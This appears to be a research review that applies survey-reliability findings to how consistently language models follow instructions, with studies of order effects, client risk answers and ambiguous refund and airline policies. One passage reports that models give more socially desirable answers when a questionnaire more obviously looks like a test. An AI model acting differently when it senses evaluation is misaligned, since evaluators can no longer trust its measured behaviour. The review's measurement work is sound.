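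Some formats improved one measure but worsened the other. When respondents expressed the strength of their opinion by choosing a number of any size, *r* was 0.12 higher than with ordinary categories, but *v* was 0.12 lower. Saris and Gallhofer explain that this format lets each person use their own scale. A person who uses the same scale every time gives repeatable answers, but those answers may not be comparable with other people's.

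The coded features explained 47% of the variation in *r*, but some of the effects may not be causal. For example, questions that came with instructions for the respondent were slightly less reliable, but Saris and Gallhofer suspect this is because researchers added instructions to questions that were already difficult.

This research led to the Survey Quality Predictor (SQP), a free tool now run by GESIS, a German social science institute. The user codes the features of a draft question, and SQP predicts the question's reliability, validity and quality, which is the product of the first two. For example, a question with a reliability of 0.81 and a validity of 0.90 has a quality of 0.73.

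The first version of SQP used a regression like the one above. Later versions use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits questions into smaller groups by their features and predicts the average of the final group. In Oberski and DeCastellarnau's simplified example tree, a question about how far a person's lifestyle benefits their health gets a predicted reliability of 0.32, and one about satisfaction with Parliament gets 0.85.

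Oberski and DeCastellarnau worked with 3,483 questions from 22 countries. For questions they kept out of the training data, half of the predicted reliabilities were within 0.03 of the experimental estimates. This test was probably easier than it looks, because the training data would often have included translations of the test questions. More than 70% of the questions came from the European Social Survey, which runs each experiment in more than 15 countries.

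The number of categories was the best predictor of reliability among the features a designer can control. The match between the numbers and labels on the scale came next, closely followed by the extent of labeling. Instructions to respondents and the total number of words contributed little. Oberski and DeCastellarnau warn against reading these results as causal, since most of the features were not varied at random.

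The current version, SQP 3.0, draws on 6,218 questions. *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions* (Felderer, Repke et al., 2026) compared four machine learning methods for its predictions and found that a random forest worked best. Topic, the number of categories and the order of the labels were again among the most influential features.

According to GESIS, the tool can't distinguish scales that ask people whether they agree with a statement from scales that ask about the matter directly, although earlier experiments found the direct kind much better. It also can't judge whether a question covers the idea the researcher has in mind. For example, "Would you choose the same job if you could choose again?" may get a good score, but people may answer it by thinking about other jobs they could have had as well as how satisfied they are with this one.

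### Do more response options help?

Like Alwin and Krosnick, the largest recent study found that longer scales were more reliable, at least for questions about oneself. Antoun and Cernat (2026), in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, extended the three-interview method to five interviews at a time and estimated the reliability of 14 measures from 341,506 people in seven countries between 2001 and 2020. Average reliability was 0.94 for factual items such as household size and 0.77 for self-assessments such as satisfaction with life. Satisfaction questions had a reliability of 0.81 with ten-point scales and 0.75 with five- or seven-point scales.

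Even with a large sample, the comparison of scales is not an experiment, because each country used only one scale length for these questions. Russia and South Korea, which had the lowest reliability overall, both used five-point scales. But even reports of weekly working hours, which involve no rating scale, had a reliability of only 0.81 in Russia, compared with 0.93 in Germany. Something other than scale length therefore seems to make Russian answers less repeatable, and it could affect the satisfaction questions too.

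Antoun and Cernat also found that questions about health "in general" were more reliable than questions about current health, at 0.85 against 0.81. Again, the wording differed between countries. Even if the effect is real, it may not mean that people understand the "in general" wording better, because current health goes up and down and the method counts brief changes as error.

Tourangeau, Yan and Sun (2019), in *Who Can You Count On?*, found the opposite, that questions with fewer response options had more reliable answers. They interviewed 524 people twice, 5 to 24 days apart, for a study of tobacco and health. Shorter questions and questions that didn't use a scale also had more reliable answers. Like the other studies, this one found factual questions more reliable than questions about attitudes.

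The studies probably disagree partly because they used different statistics. Tourangeau and colleagues counted how many people changed their answer and computed kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. Alwin and Krosnick used correlations, which hardly fall when people move by only one point on a long scale.

The number of answer options can greatly affect how many people appear to change their answers. Suppose respondents are spread evenly over a ten-point scale, and in the second interview a random half of them move one point, up or down with equal probability, except that those at either end move inward. On that scale, 50% have changed their answer. If the points are merged into two options, 1–5 and 6–10, only people who cross the middle count as changing, about 5% of respondents.

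| | Changed answers | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten options | 50% | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Two options | 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The same people, with the same small shifts in their answers, look more consistent on the short scale by two measures and on the long scale by the third. Whether more options help therefore depends on whether a change from 7 to 8 matters. This can't explain the whole dispute, because Antoun and Cernat cite earlier research that also used models of measurement error and favored shorter scales for attitude questions.

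### Four explanations for unstable answers

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse proposed that many people have no opinion on the issues that surveys cover, but assume the interviewer expects one and so answer more or less at random. If he was right, the unstable answers should come from particular people, mainly those who know little about politics. The instability should also not grow with time. If one group holds firm opinions and the rest guess, the correlation between interviews will be as high after four years as after two, because the guessers were answering at random from the start.

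The results for schooling fit this explanation. In the 1980 election study, Alwin and Krosnick found an average reliability of 0.61 among people who hadn't finished secondary school and 0.77 among college graduates. The result for "don't know" options doesn't fit, because Alwin and Krosnick left out everyone who gave that answer, which should have made the remaining respondents more consistent but didn't. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that vague questions caused most of the inconsistency. The three-interview formula can't test his claim, because guessing and vague questions both appear in it as random error.

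In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued instead that most people have many thoughts about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer from whichever come to mind first. Someone asked about welfare might think of a struggling neighbor one day and a tax bill the next, and so give different answers without guessing either time.

This predicts that people with mixed feelings will be the least consistent, even if they know a lot about the subject. Suppose a respondent recalls five thoughts at random and goes with the majority. If 90% of their thoughts favor a policy, they will give the same answer in two interviews 98% of the time. If only 60% do, the figure drops to 57%. The theory also predicts that earlier questions will affect later answers by bringing certain thoughts to mind.

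Jon Krosnick attributes less repeatable answers to people saving effort. To answer well, a respondent has to interpret the question, search their memory, form a judgment and report it. Krosnick calls taking shortcuts in this process satisficing, which *Determining Survey Satisficing of Online Longitudinal Survey Data* describes as doing the memory search or the judgment half-heartedly, or skipping them. Satisficing should be most common when a question is hard or the respondent is tired or unmotivated. Consistent with this, Tourangeau and colleagues found that conscientiousness was among the traits associated with giving the same answer twice, and that longer questions got less reliable answers.

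Low effort doesn't always make answers less stable. Someone who chooses the middle of every scale gives perfectly repeatable answers. Alwin and Krosnick suggest this as a possible reason for the "don't know" result, since people without an opinion may reliably choose the midpoint when they can't choose "don't know". Tiredness also isn't the only effect of a long questionnaire. Saris and Gallhofer found that reliability rose toward the end of long questionnaires, and they think this was because respondents were learning how to fill them in.

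The remaining explanation is that people understand the same words differently. Floyd Fowler's work on unclear terms and a series of experiments by Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad support this explanation. It predicts problems in borderline cases, however much the respondent knows or tries. Someone who bought a sofa can easily say whether they bought furniture, but someone who bought a floor lamp may say yes in one interview and no in the next, or may settle on a reading that differs from the researcher's.

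In *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (1997), Schober and Conrad tested whether letting interviewers explain a question's terms makes answers more accurate. They asked people questions from government surveys about fictional situations, so they knew the correct answers under the official definitions. Some interviewers had to read each question as written and leave its meaning to the respondent, while others could explain the terms. When the situation clearly fit the definition, almost everyone answered correctly with either kind of interviewer. When the fit was unclear, accuracy was 28% if interviewers couldn't explain the terms and 87% if they could.

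The respondents had all the facts and the questions weren't about opinions, so missing opinions and mixed feelings can't explain the errors. Low effort is also an unlikely cause, because the same people did well on the clear cases. However, the experiment measured accuracy in a single interview, so it doesn't show how often people would have changed their answers in another.

### Wording that shifts the average

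Most experiments on question wording don't measure repeatability. They give different versions of a question to two random halves of a sample and compare the results. Fowler did this in *How Unclear Terms Affect Survey Data* (1992). One question asked how many days a week people ate butter, and a revised version told them not to count margarine. More people said they never ate butter when given the revised version. The revision evidently changed what people counted, but each person could have given stable answers to either version.

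In a hypothetical survey, an interviewer asks three random groups a yes-or-no question, worded differently for each group. The interviewer later asks the same people again, using the same wording each person heard the first time. Nobody's true opinion has changed in between.

| Wording | "Yes" in each interview | Same answer both times | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 0.90 |
| B | 40% | 95% | 0.90 |
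| C | 60% | 70% | 0.38 |

B is as repeatable as A, and C is far less repeatable, but a researcher who interviews each group only once will conclude that A and B differ and that A and C are equivalent. Measuring repeatability takes a second interview, just as a tester has to run each wording of an instruction at least twice. Whether the survey findings themselves apply to language models is a separate question.

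A high correlation between interviews can also be misleading. If everyone chose a number exactly one point higher in the second interview, the correlation would still be 1, so researchers have to report the averages as well.

A drop in repeatability can be a good sign when the question has changed between interviews. In a household survey published in 2000, Conrad and Schober interviewed the same people twice about their homes and recent purchases. Nobody got explanations of the terms in the first interview, and half the respondents got them in the second. Those who did were more likely to change their answers, and their reasons matched the official definitions more closely. The others were more consistent, in part because some misread the question the same way twice.

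## Whether survey findings carry over to language models

A survey asks many people a question once or a few times each, whereas a tester usually asks one model the same question many times. This matters because reliability compares random error with real differences between respondents, and there are no such differences when one model is tested under one instruction.

### What takes the respondents' place

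The closest substitute is a set of scenarios. The shop could send its refund assistant many complaints, several times each, and record which ones it escalates. Reliability would then be the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between complaints.

If the assistant escalates each trivial complaint in 5% of runs and each serious one in 95%, a test with equal numbers of both has a total variance of 0.25. The variance between complaints is 0.45² = 0.2025, or 81% of the total, so reliability is 0.81. If the tester then drops the serious complaints, reliability falls to zero, because the remaining complaints all have the same 5% rate. The assistant is as steady as before, since two runs on the same complaint still match 90.5% of the time. Only the choice of complaints has changed. Survey reliability also depends on who answers, but a survey researcher samples a real population,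 while a tester may have made up the complaints.

Survey questions are also meant to reveal differences that already exist between people, while instructions are meant to cause behavior and often to remove differences. For example, a rule to look up the order before doing anything else works best when the assistant follows it for every complaint. The outcomes then have no variance, so the reliability formula divides zero by zero, but the adherence rate and self-agreement remain usable.

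Rewording therefore affects survey respondents and language models differently. If a respondent already has an opinion on school spending, a clearer question can measure that opinion with less error. An instruction is part of the input from which the model computes its probabilities, so a clearer version may change the behavior itself. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns that a prompt that specifies a task too strongly may measure how well the model follows instructions. This is a problem for psychologists, but instruction writers want to measure how well the model follows instructions.

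Some researchers treat different models as the respondents. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs of a personality questionnaire. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.915 for averages over 35 repeated items, although models gave the same answer to an identical item only 70.5% of the time. Even a perfect correlation would only show that the models keep their positions relative to each other, which is of little use to someone who deploys one of them.

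Other researchers try to recreate a human population by giving one model many personal profiles. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. Changing the job role in a profile shifted the answers by about as much as real managers' answers differ from those of other staff. However, the simulated employees' answers varied less within each questionnaire than the real employees' answers did, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points instead of 1.19. The best model did no better on the study's overall measure of similarity to the human data than a statistical formula that used no language model.

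A model's probabilities also may not resemble a spread of opinion. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, measured the probabilities that a small Qwen model assigned to "yes" and "no" on pairs of survey questions. For 17 of 18 pairs, these probabilities were close to 0 or 1. A 60–40 split in a poll mostly reflects disagreement between people, which has no equivalent in repeated runs of one model.

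Two of the traditional kinds of reliability match comparisons that testers make. In Lin's terms, test–retest reliability concerns the same prompt given again, so it reflects run-to-run variation if the model hasn't changed. Parallel-forms reliability concerns prompts worded differently but meant to be equivalent, so it reflects prompt sensitivity. Lin also warns against counting 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 independent participants. Those outputs can give a very precise estimate of that model's probabilities under one prompt, but they contain no information about other models or prompts.

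### Survey questions with altered wording

In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether changes to survey questions affect models the way they affect people. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes the results for nine models and 2,578 pairs of questions. The models generally did not respond to the changes as people do. Training on human feedback made them less sensitive to changes that bias people's answers, but more sensitive to changes that don't, such as typing errors.

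Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran a larger test with questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. They gave nine models the original questions and versions with ten kinds of changes, in over 167,000 simulated interviews. Paraphrasing a question usually changed the answers more than replacing single words with synonyms. Random wrong letters changed them more than swapped letters, and a paraphrase combined with a reversed answer scale changed them the most in nearly every model.

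All nine models tested chose an option more often when it came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose one option over 20 times as often in last place as in first. Rupprecht and colleagues call this a human-like bias because people also tend to favor the last option when an interviewer reads the list aloud. According to Kang, a larger version of the study found the same tendency in almost all of its 18 models.

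Other experiments make it doubtful that models share one human-like order effect:

- Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, found that models without instruction training favored the first option. Instruction training cut the variance in responses by about half.
- In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved a small Phi-3 model's average answers by a fifth of the scale's length, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.
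- *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found an average shift of only 2.1 percentage points toward the first option in more recent models. In 82.7% of combinations of model and question, all 33 answers were the same, although 12 of the 33 runs had the options reversed. GPT-5 mini was an exception. Its answers shifted toward the first option when it restated its view freely and toward the last when it had to answer yes or no.

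So order effects have become small in many recent models, and where they persist, their direction depends on the model and the answer format.

The order of whole questions can matter too. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked people and models about affordable housing nearby and farther away, and varied which question came first. For four models, the order significantly changed an estimate of how much distance matters, by 0.10 to 0.37. The estimate for people changed by 0.04, which was not significant. This doesn't prove that the models were more sensitive to order, because the uncertainty interval for the change in people's estimate, −0.17 to 0.24, includes two of the four models' shifts.

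People tend to agree with statements whatever their content, but language models have no common tendency of this kind. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found some current models strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no". It also cites a 2025 study by Braun, with nearly 38,000 question variations, in which models leaned toward "no" in English.

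*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* reports social desirability bias in every model tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models gave more socially desirable answers to a personality test when they got several questions at once, perhaps because this made it more obvious that the text was a test. The bias was stronger in larger and newer models. In Rupprecht and colleagues' data, adding a middle option moved the larger models' answers toward the center on every scale, but its effect on the smaller models was inconsistent.

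Rupprecht and colleagues also found that nearly all models were less robust on longer scales, and they recommend shorter ones. But they counted an answer as fully robust only if its distribution stayed exactly the same. This criterion penalizes longer scales, much as counting changed answers does in surveys of people. Random differences between runs can also prevent an exact match, so the measure mixes run-to-run variation with prompt sensitivity.

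In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) made the most direct comparison by giving people and models the same changed instructions for labeling short texts, for example by offensiveness or emotion. Replacing the set of labels or its format changed the answers of both groups. Typing errors and reversed labels affected people less than models. Ten people labeled each text under each prompt, while each model labeled it 100 times. The study therefore compares how instructions change the spread of answers across different people and across repeated runs of a model, but can't show whether one person would answer more consistently than one model.

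Results for attitude questions may not carry over to other tasks. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared questions about beliefs with objective ones and found that the effect of a prompt change depended strongly on the type of question, as well as on the model. Choosing an option on a form is also very different from handling a refund, and Lin warns that a model's answers about itself may not predict what it does in related tasks.

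### Hypersensitivity in psychological tests

Lin uses the term prompt hypersensitivity for large reactions to details that shouldn't matter, such as punctuation, spacing and option labels. For example, researchers had reported that GPT models showed human-like preferences in moral dilemmas, but Oh and Demberg (2025) reversed many of those preferences by renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Rephrasing the request for a one-word answer as a question also changed some judgments.

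Lin reports from the same study that trivial changes can make a model change its answer over 70% of the time. Abdurahman and colleagues (2024) report a shift of up to 164% in how often a model assigned texts to one moral category. This is relative to the starting rate, so a category assigned to 10% of texts would rise to about 26%. Lin also cites differences of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats, but these are differences in task accuracy, which rigid scoring can exaggerate.

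All three results are extreme and mostly come from older models, so they are weak evidence of how much changing a label typically matters today. They do show that a score can be identical every time a prompt is repeated and still depend on an arbitrary detail of that prompt. Lin gives the related example of models that agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts.

### When the unreliable answer comes from a person

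Survey findings apply directly when a model acts on what a person tells it. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, October 2026) examined this for financial advice, which depends heavily on how much risk clients say they will accept. In a US panel survey, 3,712 people had answered the same four-option question about risk in 2007 and again in 2009. The second time, 41% chose a different answer, and the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47.

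Bakshi and colleagues then asked seven models what share of savings 800 of these households should hold in stocks. Each household's age, income, wealth and education stayed the same, and only the risk answer changed from the one given in 2007 to the one given in 2009. As a control, they sent some prompts twice without any change. The average differences in the recommended share, in percentage points, included:

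| Model | 2007 answer against 2009 answer | Only households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

Across all seven models, the advice moved by 10.5 to 16.3 points when a client's answers came from different years, and by 0.6 to 4.2 points when the prompt was identical. A rough calculation from these figures, treating households as respondents, puts the reliability of the models' advice at about 0.95 or higher. The models were steady, but the advice to a client could still change greatly because the client's answers changed.

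Some clients had probably changed their minds, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews. But results were similar in a European study whose participants answered questions about risk twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. Their two answers correlated at 0.57 and moved the models' advice by 11.2 to 17.7 points.

Three rewritten prompts, including one that told the model to act in the client's best interest, changed these swings by at most 2.5 points on average, so the problem persists under different wordings. We can't tell from this result how much the advice for one fixed answer differs between wordings, which is the usual measure of prompt sensitivity.

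How far should the advice move? If an answer is partly error, a sensible adviser will discount it and rely more on what the client's other facts predict. With *x* as the stated answer and *m* as the answer predicted from those facts, the best linear estimate of the true attitude is

t̂ = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

ρ is the answer's reliability and R² is the share of its variance that the facts explain. With ρ = 0.47 and R² = 0.21, λ is 0.33, so a one-level change in the answer should move the estimate by a third of a level.

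To measure how each model responds to a reliable answer, Bakshi and colleagues added a line saying that answers to this question are very reliable. The models' actual swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as this response would be after discounting for unreliability. This comparison assumes that the models applied no discount when given the added line and that every change between interviews was error. If the true reliability were 0.8, the ratio would be only 1.3 to 1.5 for six models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would show no clear excess.

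Telling the models that the risk answer was unreliable made most of them more stable, but it worsened the advice for clients who had refused to take any risk, whose average recommended stock allocation rose from 4% to 22%. A clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, a one-level change in the answer moved the advice by 33.5 points. The difference fell to 1.9 points when the client explained that the new answer was a mistake, and the models still followed the change when the client confirmed it. Unlike the warning, the question let the models learn whether the change was a mistake, though real clients may reply less clearly than the script.

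### Which explanations still apply

Survey researchers have four main explanations for unstable answers, but none easily accounts for the effects of typing errors, option letters and reversed labels on models. People mostly ignore such details, but they change the tokens from which a model computes its probabilities.

Saving effort is the least convincing explanation. A model can favor the middle option or agree with everything, as a bored respondent might, but training and the position of the options can account for this. Lin reports that models become less consistent as a conversation grows. This looks like fatigue, but Lin attributes it to recent text outweighing earlier text.

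Converse described people who answer at random because they have no opinion. Language models behave in a partly similar way when the scores for different answers are nearly tied and a random draw decides the outcome. However, a model with no good basis for an answer may still give the same one every time. The near-certain probabilities in Kang and the identical answers in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* show how common such fixed responses are.

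Zaller and Feldman's theory, that people answer from whichever thoughts come to mind, could apply to models that write out their reasoning. If the reasoning in one run happens to mention the customer's anger and in another the small sum involved, the refund assistant may escalate only in the first. The effect of question order also fits models, because earlier text influences their later answers. But none of these experiments tested whether the considerations in a model's reasoning cause its answers to vary.

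Of the four explanations, unclear meaning most plausibly carries over to language models, because it depends on the text and the case and requires no human motives or memory. Li and colleagues found that new labels changed the answers of both people and models, as one would expect if labels help define the task. Errica and colleagues give an example closer to an instruction, in which adding one sentence with a missing rule about dates corrected many answers. The survey research also suggests looking for problems in borderline cases, such as a complaint that is only arguably "serious", but it doesn't imply that a model's answers in such a case will vary between runs.

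## Vague and ambiguous terms

An instruction is ambiguous in a given case when its text allows more than one defensible reading. Most rules are clear for some cases and ambiguous for others, so a writer can reread a rule many times without noticing the ambiguity. Several experiments offer evidence on whether language models behave less consistently in ambiguous cases.

Return policies are full of examples. Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, a benchmark for customer service agents, sorted the unclear clauses in Amazon's return policy into five types:

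| Type | Meaning | Clause, shortened | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | A term has borderline cases | Items must be "in original or unused condition" | Does trying an item once count as use? |
| Incompleteness | The clause lacks information that a single clear reading needs | The shop won't send returned items back, except "certain Luxury Stores items" | Which items? |
| Coordination ambiguity | A list, or a word such as "and" or "or", allows several logical readings | Items should have tags attached, seals intact and the original packaging | Does one missing tag rule out the return or only reduce the refund? |
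| Missing condition | The rule gives no consequence or exception for a case it covers | Items from different orders should not share a return | What happens if they do? |
| Semantic ambiguity | The words and grammar are clear, but the meaning depends on context | A fee may apply without a drop-off or completed pickup by the "return by date" | What if the carrier comes a day late? |

The types overlap. The clause about condition is vague because of "unused", and its "or" can be read in two ways. Incompleteness and missing conditions are close to underspecification, where the text omits a requirement altogether.

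### From two readings to two outcomes

In one DRIP-R task, a customer wants to return three items that arrived 11 days ago. The customer tested a pair of headphones for about two hours, used a charger once and has not opened a laptop cover. All the packaging is intact.

On a strict reading, "unused" means nobody has used the item, so the agent refuses to take back the headphones. On a looser reading, "original condition" is enough, so headphones that look and work as they did on delivery qualify for a full refund. Both readings are defensible, since customers can hardly judge headphones without putting them on, but the shop can't honestly sell a tested pair as new. The laptop cover qualifies for a refund under either reading.

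If a model reads the clause strictly in 70% of runs, and each reading always leads to its own outcome, self-agreement on the headphones is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Self-agreement rises to 96% if the model reads the clause strictly in 98% of runs, although the clause is just as ambiguous to the customer.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that GPT-5 interpreted an airline's cancellation policy differently in two runs of the same task. The policy listed four conditions, including travel insurance, under which a flight "can be cancelled". These conditions might govern whether a customer can cancel at all, or only whether the customer gets a refund. In one run, GPT-5 told the customer that the policy did not let it cancel the booking. In the other, it described the conditions as applying to cancellation for a refund.

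### Repeated runs under an ambiguous policy

DRIP-R is the most direct attempt to measure how often this happens. It combines 40 return requests with 10 customer personalities to create 400 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent talks to a customer played by GPT-4o mini for up to 20 turns and can look up the order. The conversation ends in one of seven outcomes: a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a denial, a handover to a human, or the customer giving up.

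Borkakoty and colleagues ran four models as the agent. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. The researchers then ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios. The last column below shows self-agreement corrected for chance, using a baseline explained under the table.

| Model | Self-agreement | κ with a 20% baseline |
|---|---|---|
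| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.7% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.6% | 0.10 |

The baseline pools the outcomes of all four models. Of these, 34% were full refunds, 18% denials, 16% handovers, 13% partial refunds, 8% customers giving up, 6% replacements and 5% gift cards. Two outcomes drawn at random from this mix match about 20% of the time. Compared with this baseline, knowing the scenario helped very little in predicting what GPT-OSS-120B would do.

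However, each model has its own mix of outcomes and so its own rate of chance agreement. Borkakoty and colleagues report a κ of 0.47 for GPT-4.1, which implies that two of its runs on unrelated scenarios would match about 42% of the time. Part of GPT-4.1's consistency therefore comes from a general tendency to produce certain outcomes. For GPT-OSS-120B, κ would be at most 0.17, because chance agreement among seven outcomes can't fall below 14%.

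Pairs of different models are a fairer comparison for these figures than the 4.2%, because four outcomes match much less often than two. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed on 21.1% of the 98 scenarios, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen on 41.7%. Two runs of the same model therefore matched more often than runs of different models, though for GPT-5 the difference was small.

Self-agreement did not clearly depend on the type of ambiguity. Averaged over the four models, it ranged from 37% for missing conditions to 51% for semantic ambiguity, but the margins of error were at least 11 points. The benchmark also isn't well suited to separating the types, since a typical task contains three of them.

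### What DRIP-R leaves open

These figures don't isolate the agent's run-to-run variation, because GPT-4o mini, which simulated the customer, wrote new messages in every run. If the customer mentions the two hours of testing in one conversation but not in the next, the outcome could change even if the agent reads "unused" the same way. Replaying fixed customer messages would remove this problem, but Borkakoty and colleagues leave that for later work.

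The selection of tasks also favored unstable ones. An expert picked 60 ambiguous tasks, and the researchers then asked one model to resolve each one three times. They kept all 35 tasks on which the answer changed and only 5 of the 25 on which it didn't. Models therefore probably agree with themselves on ambiguous policies more often than DRIP-R suggests. The 25 steady tasks also show that a model can give the same answer three times to a question that an expert chose for its ambiguity.

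People found the tasks ambiguous too. Three annotators, who saw no model output, marked which outcomes were plausible for ten of the tasks. They found about four plausible outcomes per task and disagreed about at least one outcome on nine of the ten.

A smaller test with an airline policy did not select tasks for instability. Over three runs, GPT-4.1 changed its outcome in 16 of 100 scenarios and GPT-5 in 46. Merging outcome labels that meant nearly the same thing reduced GPT-5's count to 23. Some of the apparent instability in the retail results may also come from fine distinctions between labels.

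DRIP-R's most important limitation is that it doesn't measure how often the same agents repeat themselves when the policy is clear, so it can't show how much of the variation comes from ambiguity.

The closest thing to a control is a test on 80 scenarios with three versions of the prompt. One had the original policy, another added text that resolved the ambiguities, and the third added a hard rule for resolving the case. A judge model scored the conversations on four dimensions. Clarifying the policy improved scores in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dimension. Borkakoty and colleagues report that resolving the ambiguities raised policy adherence by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, compared with a standard deviation of at most 0.11 between repeated sets of runs.

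Averaged over the models, the hard rule scored lower than the clarified policy on every dimension. The researchers explain that a fixed directive can force an outcome that contradicts the agent's own reasoning. Suppose the clarified policy defines "unused" as "free of visible wear", while the hard rule requires a denial for all opened electronics. An agent that has just established that the headphones look new can reason from the definition to a refund. Under the hard rule, it has to deny the refund even though nothing in the conversation supports a denial. Several of the judge's criteria concern whether the outcome follows from the conversation, so this mismatch lowers the score. According to Borkakoty and colleagues, the hard rule helped models that simply complied but hurt those that reasoned from context.

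These are all quality scores, so the test doesn't show whether either change made outcomes more repeatable. A rule that dictates the outcome could easily lower conversation quality while raising self-agreement.

### Comparing ambiguous and clear cases

Cao makes a small-scale version of the comparison that DRIP-R lacks. The study used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests under a written policy. Before looking at any results, Cao searched the airline policy for clauses with more than one defensible reading and found 15. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on one of these clauses. Three models then attempted every task four times.

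The benchmark scores each run as a success or a failure against one approved answer. The variance between runs of the same task averaged 0.110 on the seven ambiguous tasks and 0.068 on the other 43. Two runs of the same model got the same score 71% of the time on the ambiguous tasks and 82% on the others.

This is the best evidence so far that ambiguity and instability go together, but it is limited because seven tasks are a small sample. Cao also confirmed ambiguities only on tasks that at least one run had failed, so every task that all runs passed went into the comparison group. Those tasks have no variance, which exaggerates the difference between the groups.

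The same data contain an ambiguous clause that models read consistently. The airline's agents may offer compensation for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The approved answer treats the change or cancellation as optional. The models treated it as required and withheld the compensation, failing 23 of 24 runs on the two tasks that depend on this clause.

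Ambiguous text does no harm when something other than the text determines the outcome. The benchmark's retail policy allows one modification per order but doesn't make clear whether a failed attempt counts. After a modification, the software changes the order's status and rejects further changes, so the agent can't act on either reading. Cao found two ambiguities in the retail policy, and neither affected any of the 114 tasks. The airline's software, however, doesn't check whether a customer is eligible to cancel, so the outcome depends on how the agent reads the policy.

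Developers of a later version of the benchmark revised all seven ambiguous airline tasks but didn't change the policy. They set opposite answers for two tasks that depend on the same clause, allowing a customer to upgrade a ticket and then change the flight in one task but not in the other. Adding one sentence to the policy could have settled both tasks and any future ones like them.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks contracts against company policies. At temperature zero, the system gave the same decision in all ten runs for 97% of the pairs of policy and contract. The decisions that changed were concentrated in a few ambiguous combinations of policy and contract clause. This fits the idea that ambiguity makes outcomes nearly equally likely, so rounding errors can change which one the model picks. The evidence would be stronger if someone had labeled the ambiguous combinations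 before seeing which decisions changed.

By contrast, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that ambiguity made little difference to how often verdicts flipped when researchers reworded a judge model's policy. With GPT-5.4 mini, rewording flipped 2.7% of verdicts on clear items and 3.8% on ambiguous ones. Gemini Flash had the largest gap, with 21.5% and 25.9%. These figures measure prompt sensitivity, so they don't contradict a link between ambiguity and run-to-run variation, but they do show that rewording can change verdicts even on clear items.

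### Five models applying the same rules

Model developers face the same problem with the broad principles they use in training. In constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a model judges responses against a written list of principles, and those judgments help train the final model. Ambiguous principles may lead to inconsistent judgments and therefore inconsistent training.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently models apply such principles. The researchers took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models and rephrased each as a requirement, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five open models then read real conversations between users and chatbots and judged whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule.

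For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. The disagreement is milder than it sounds, because a single dissenter is enough to break a consensus. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, they would be unanimous in only half of all cases.

The judges disagreed much more often on some rules than on others. They failed to agree in 94% of conversations on a rule that responses must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and in 86% on one requiring "a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The rates were 24% for opposing torture and slavery and 21% for respecting freedom of thought and religion.

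Many of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with equality or human rights. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, it is unclear whether a helpful answer would "clearly recognize" a right to equality. One judge might fail it because it never mentions equality, and another might pass it because nothing in it violates the principle. He et al. note that constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a rule applies to a situation.

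They also had a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, apply every rule under 12 strategies for interpreting it. The equality rule had divided the five models more than any other, but Qwen applied it the most consistently of all 56 rules, with an entropy of only 0.03 bits across strategies.

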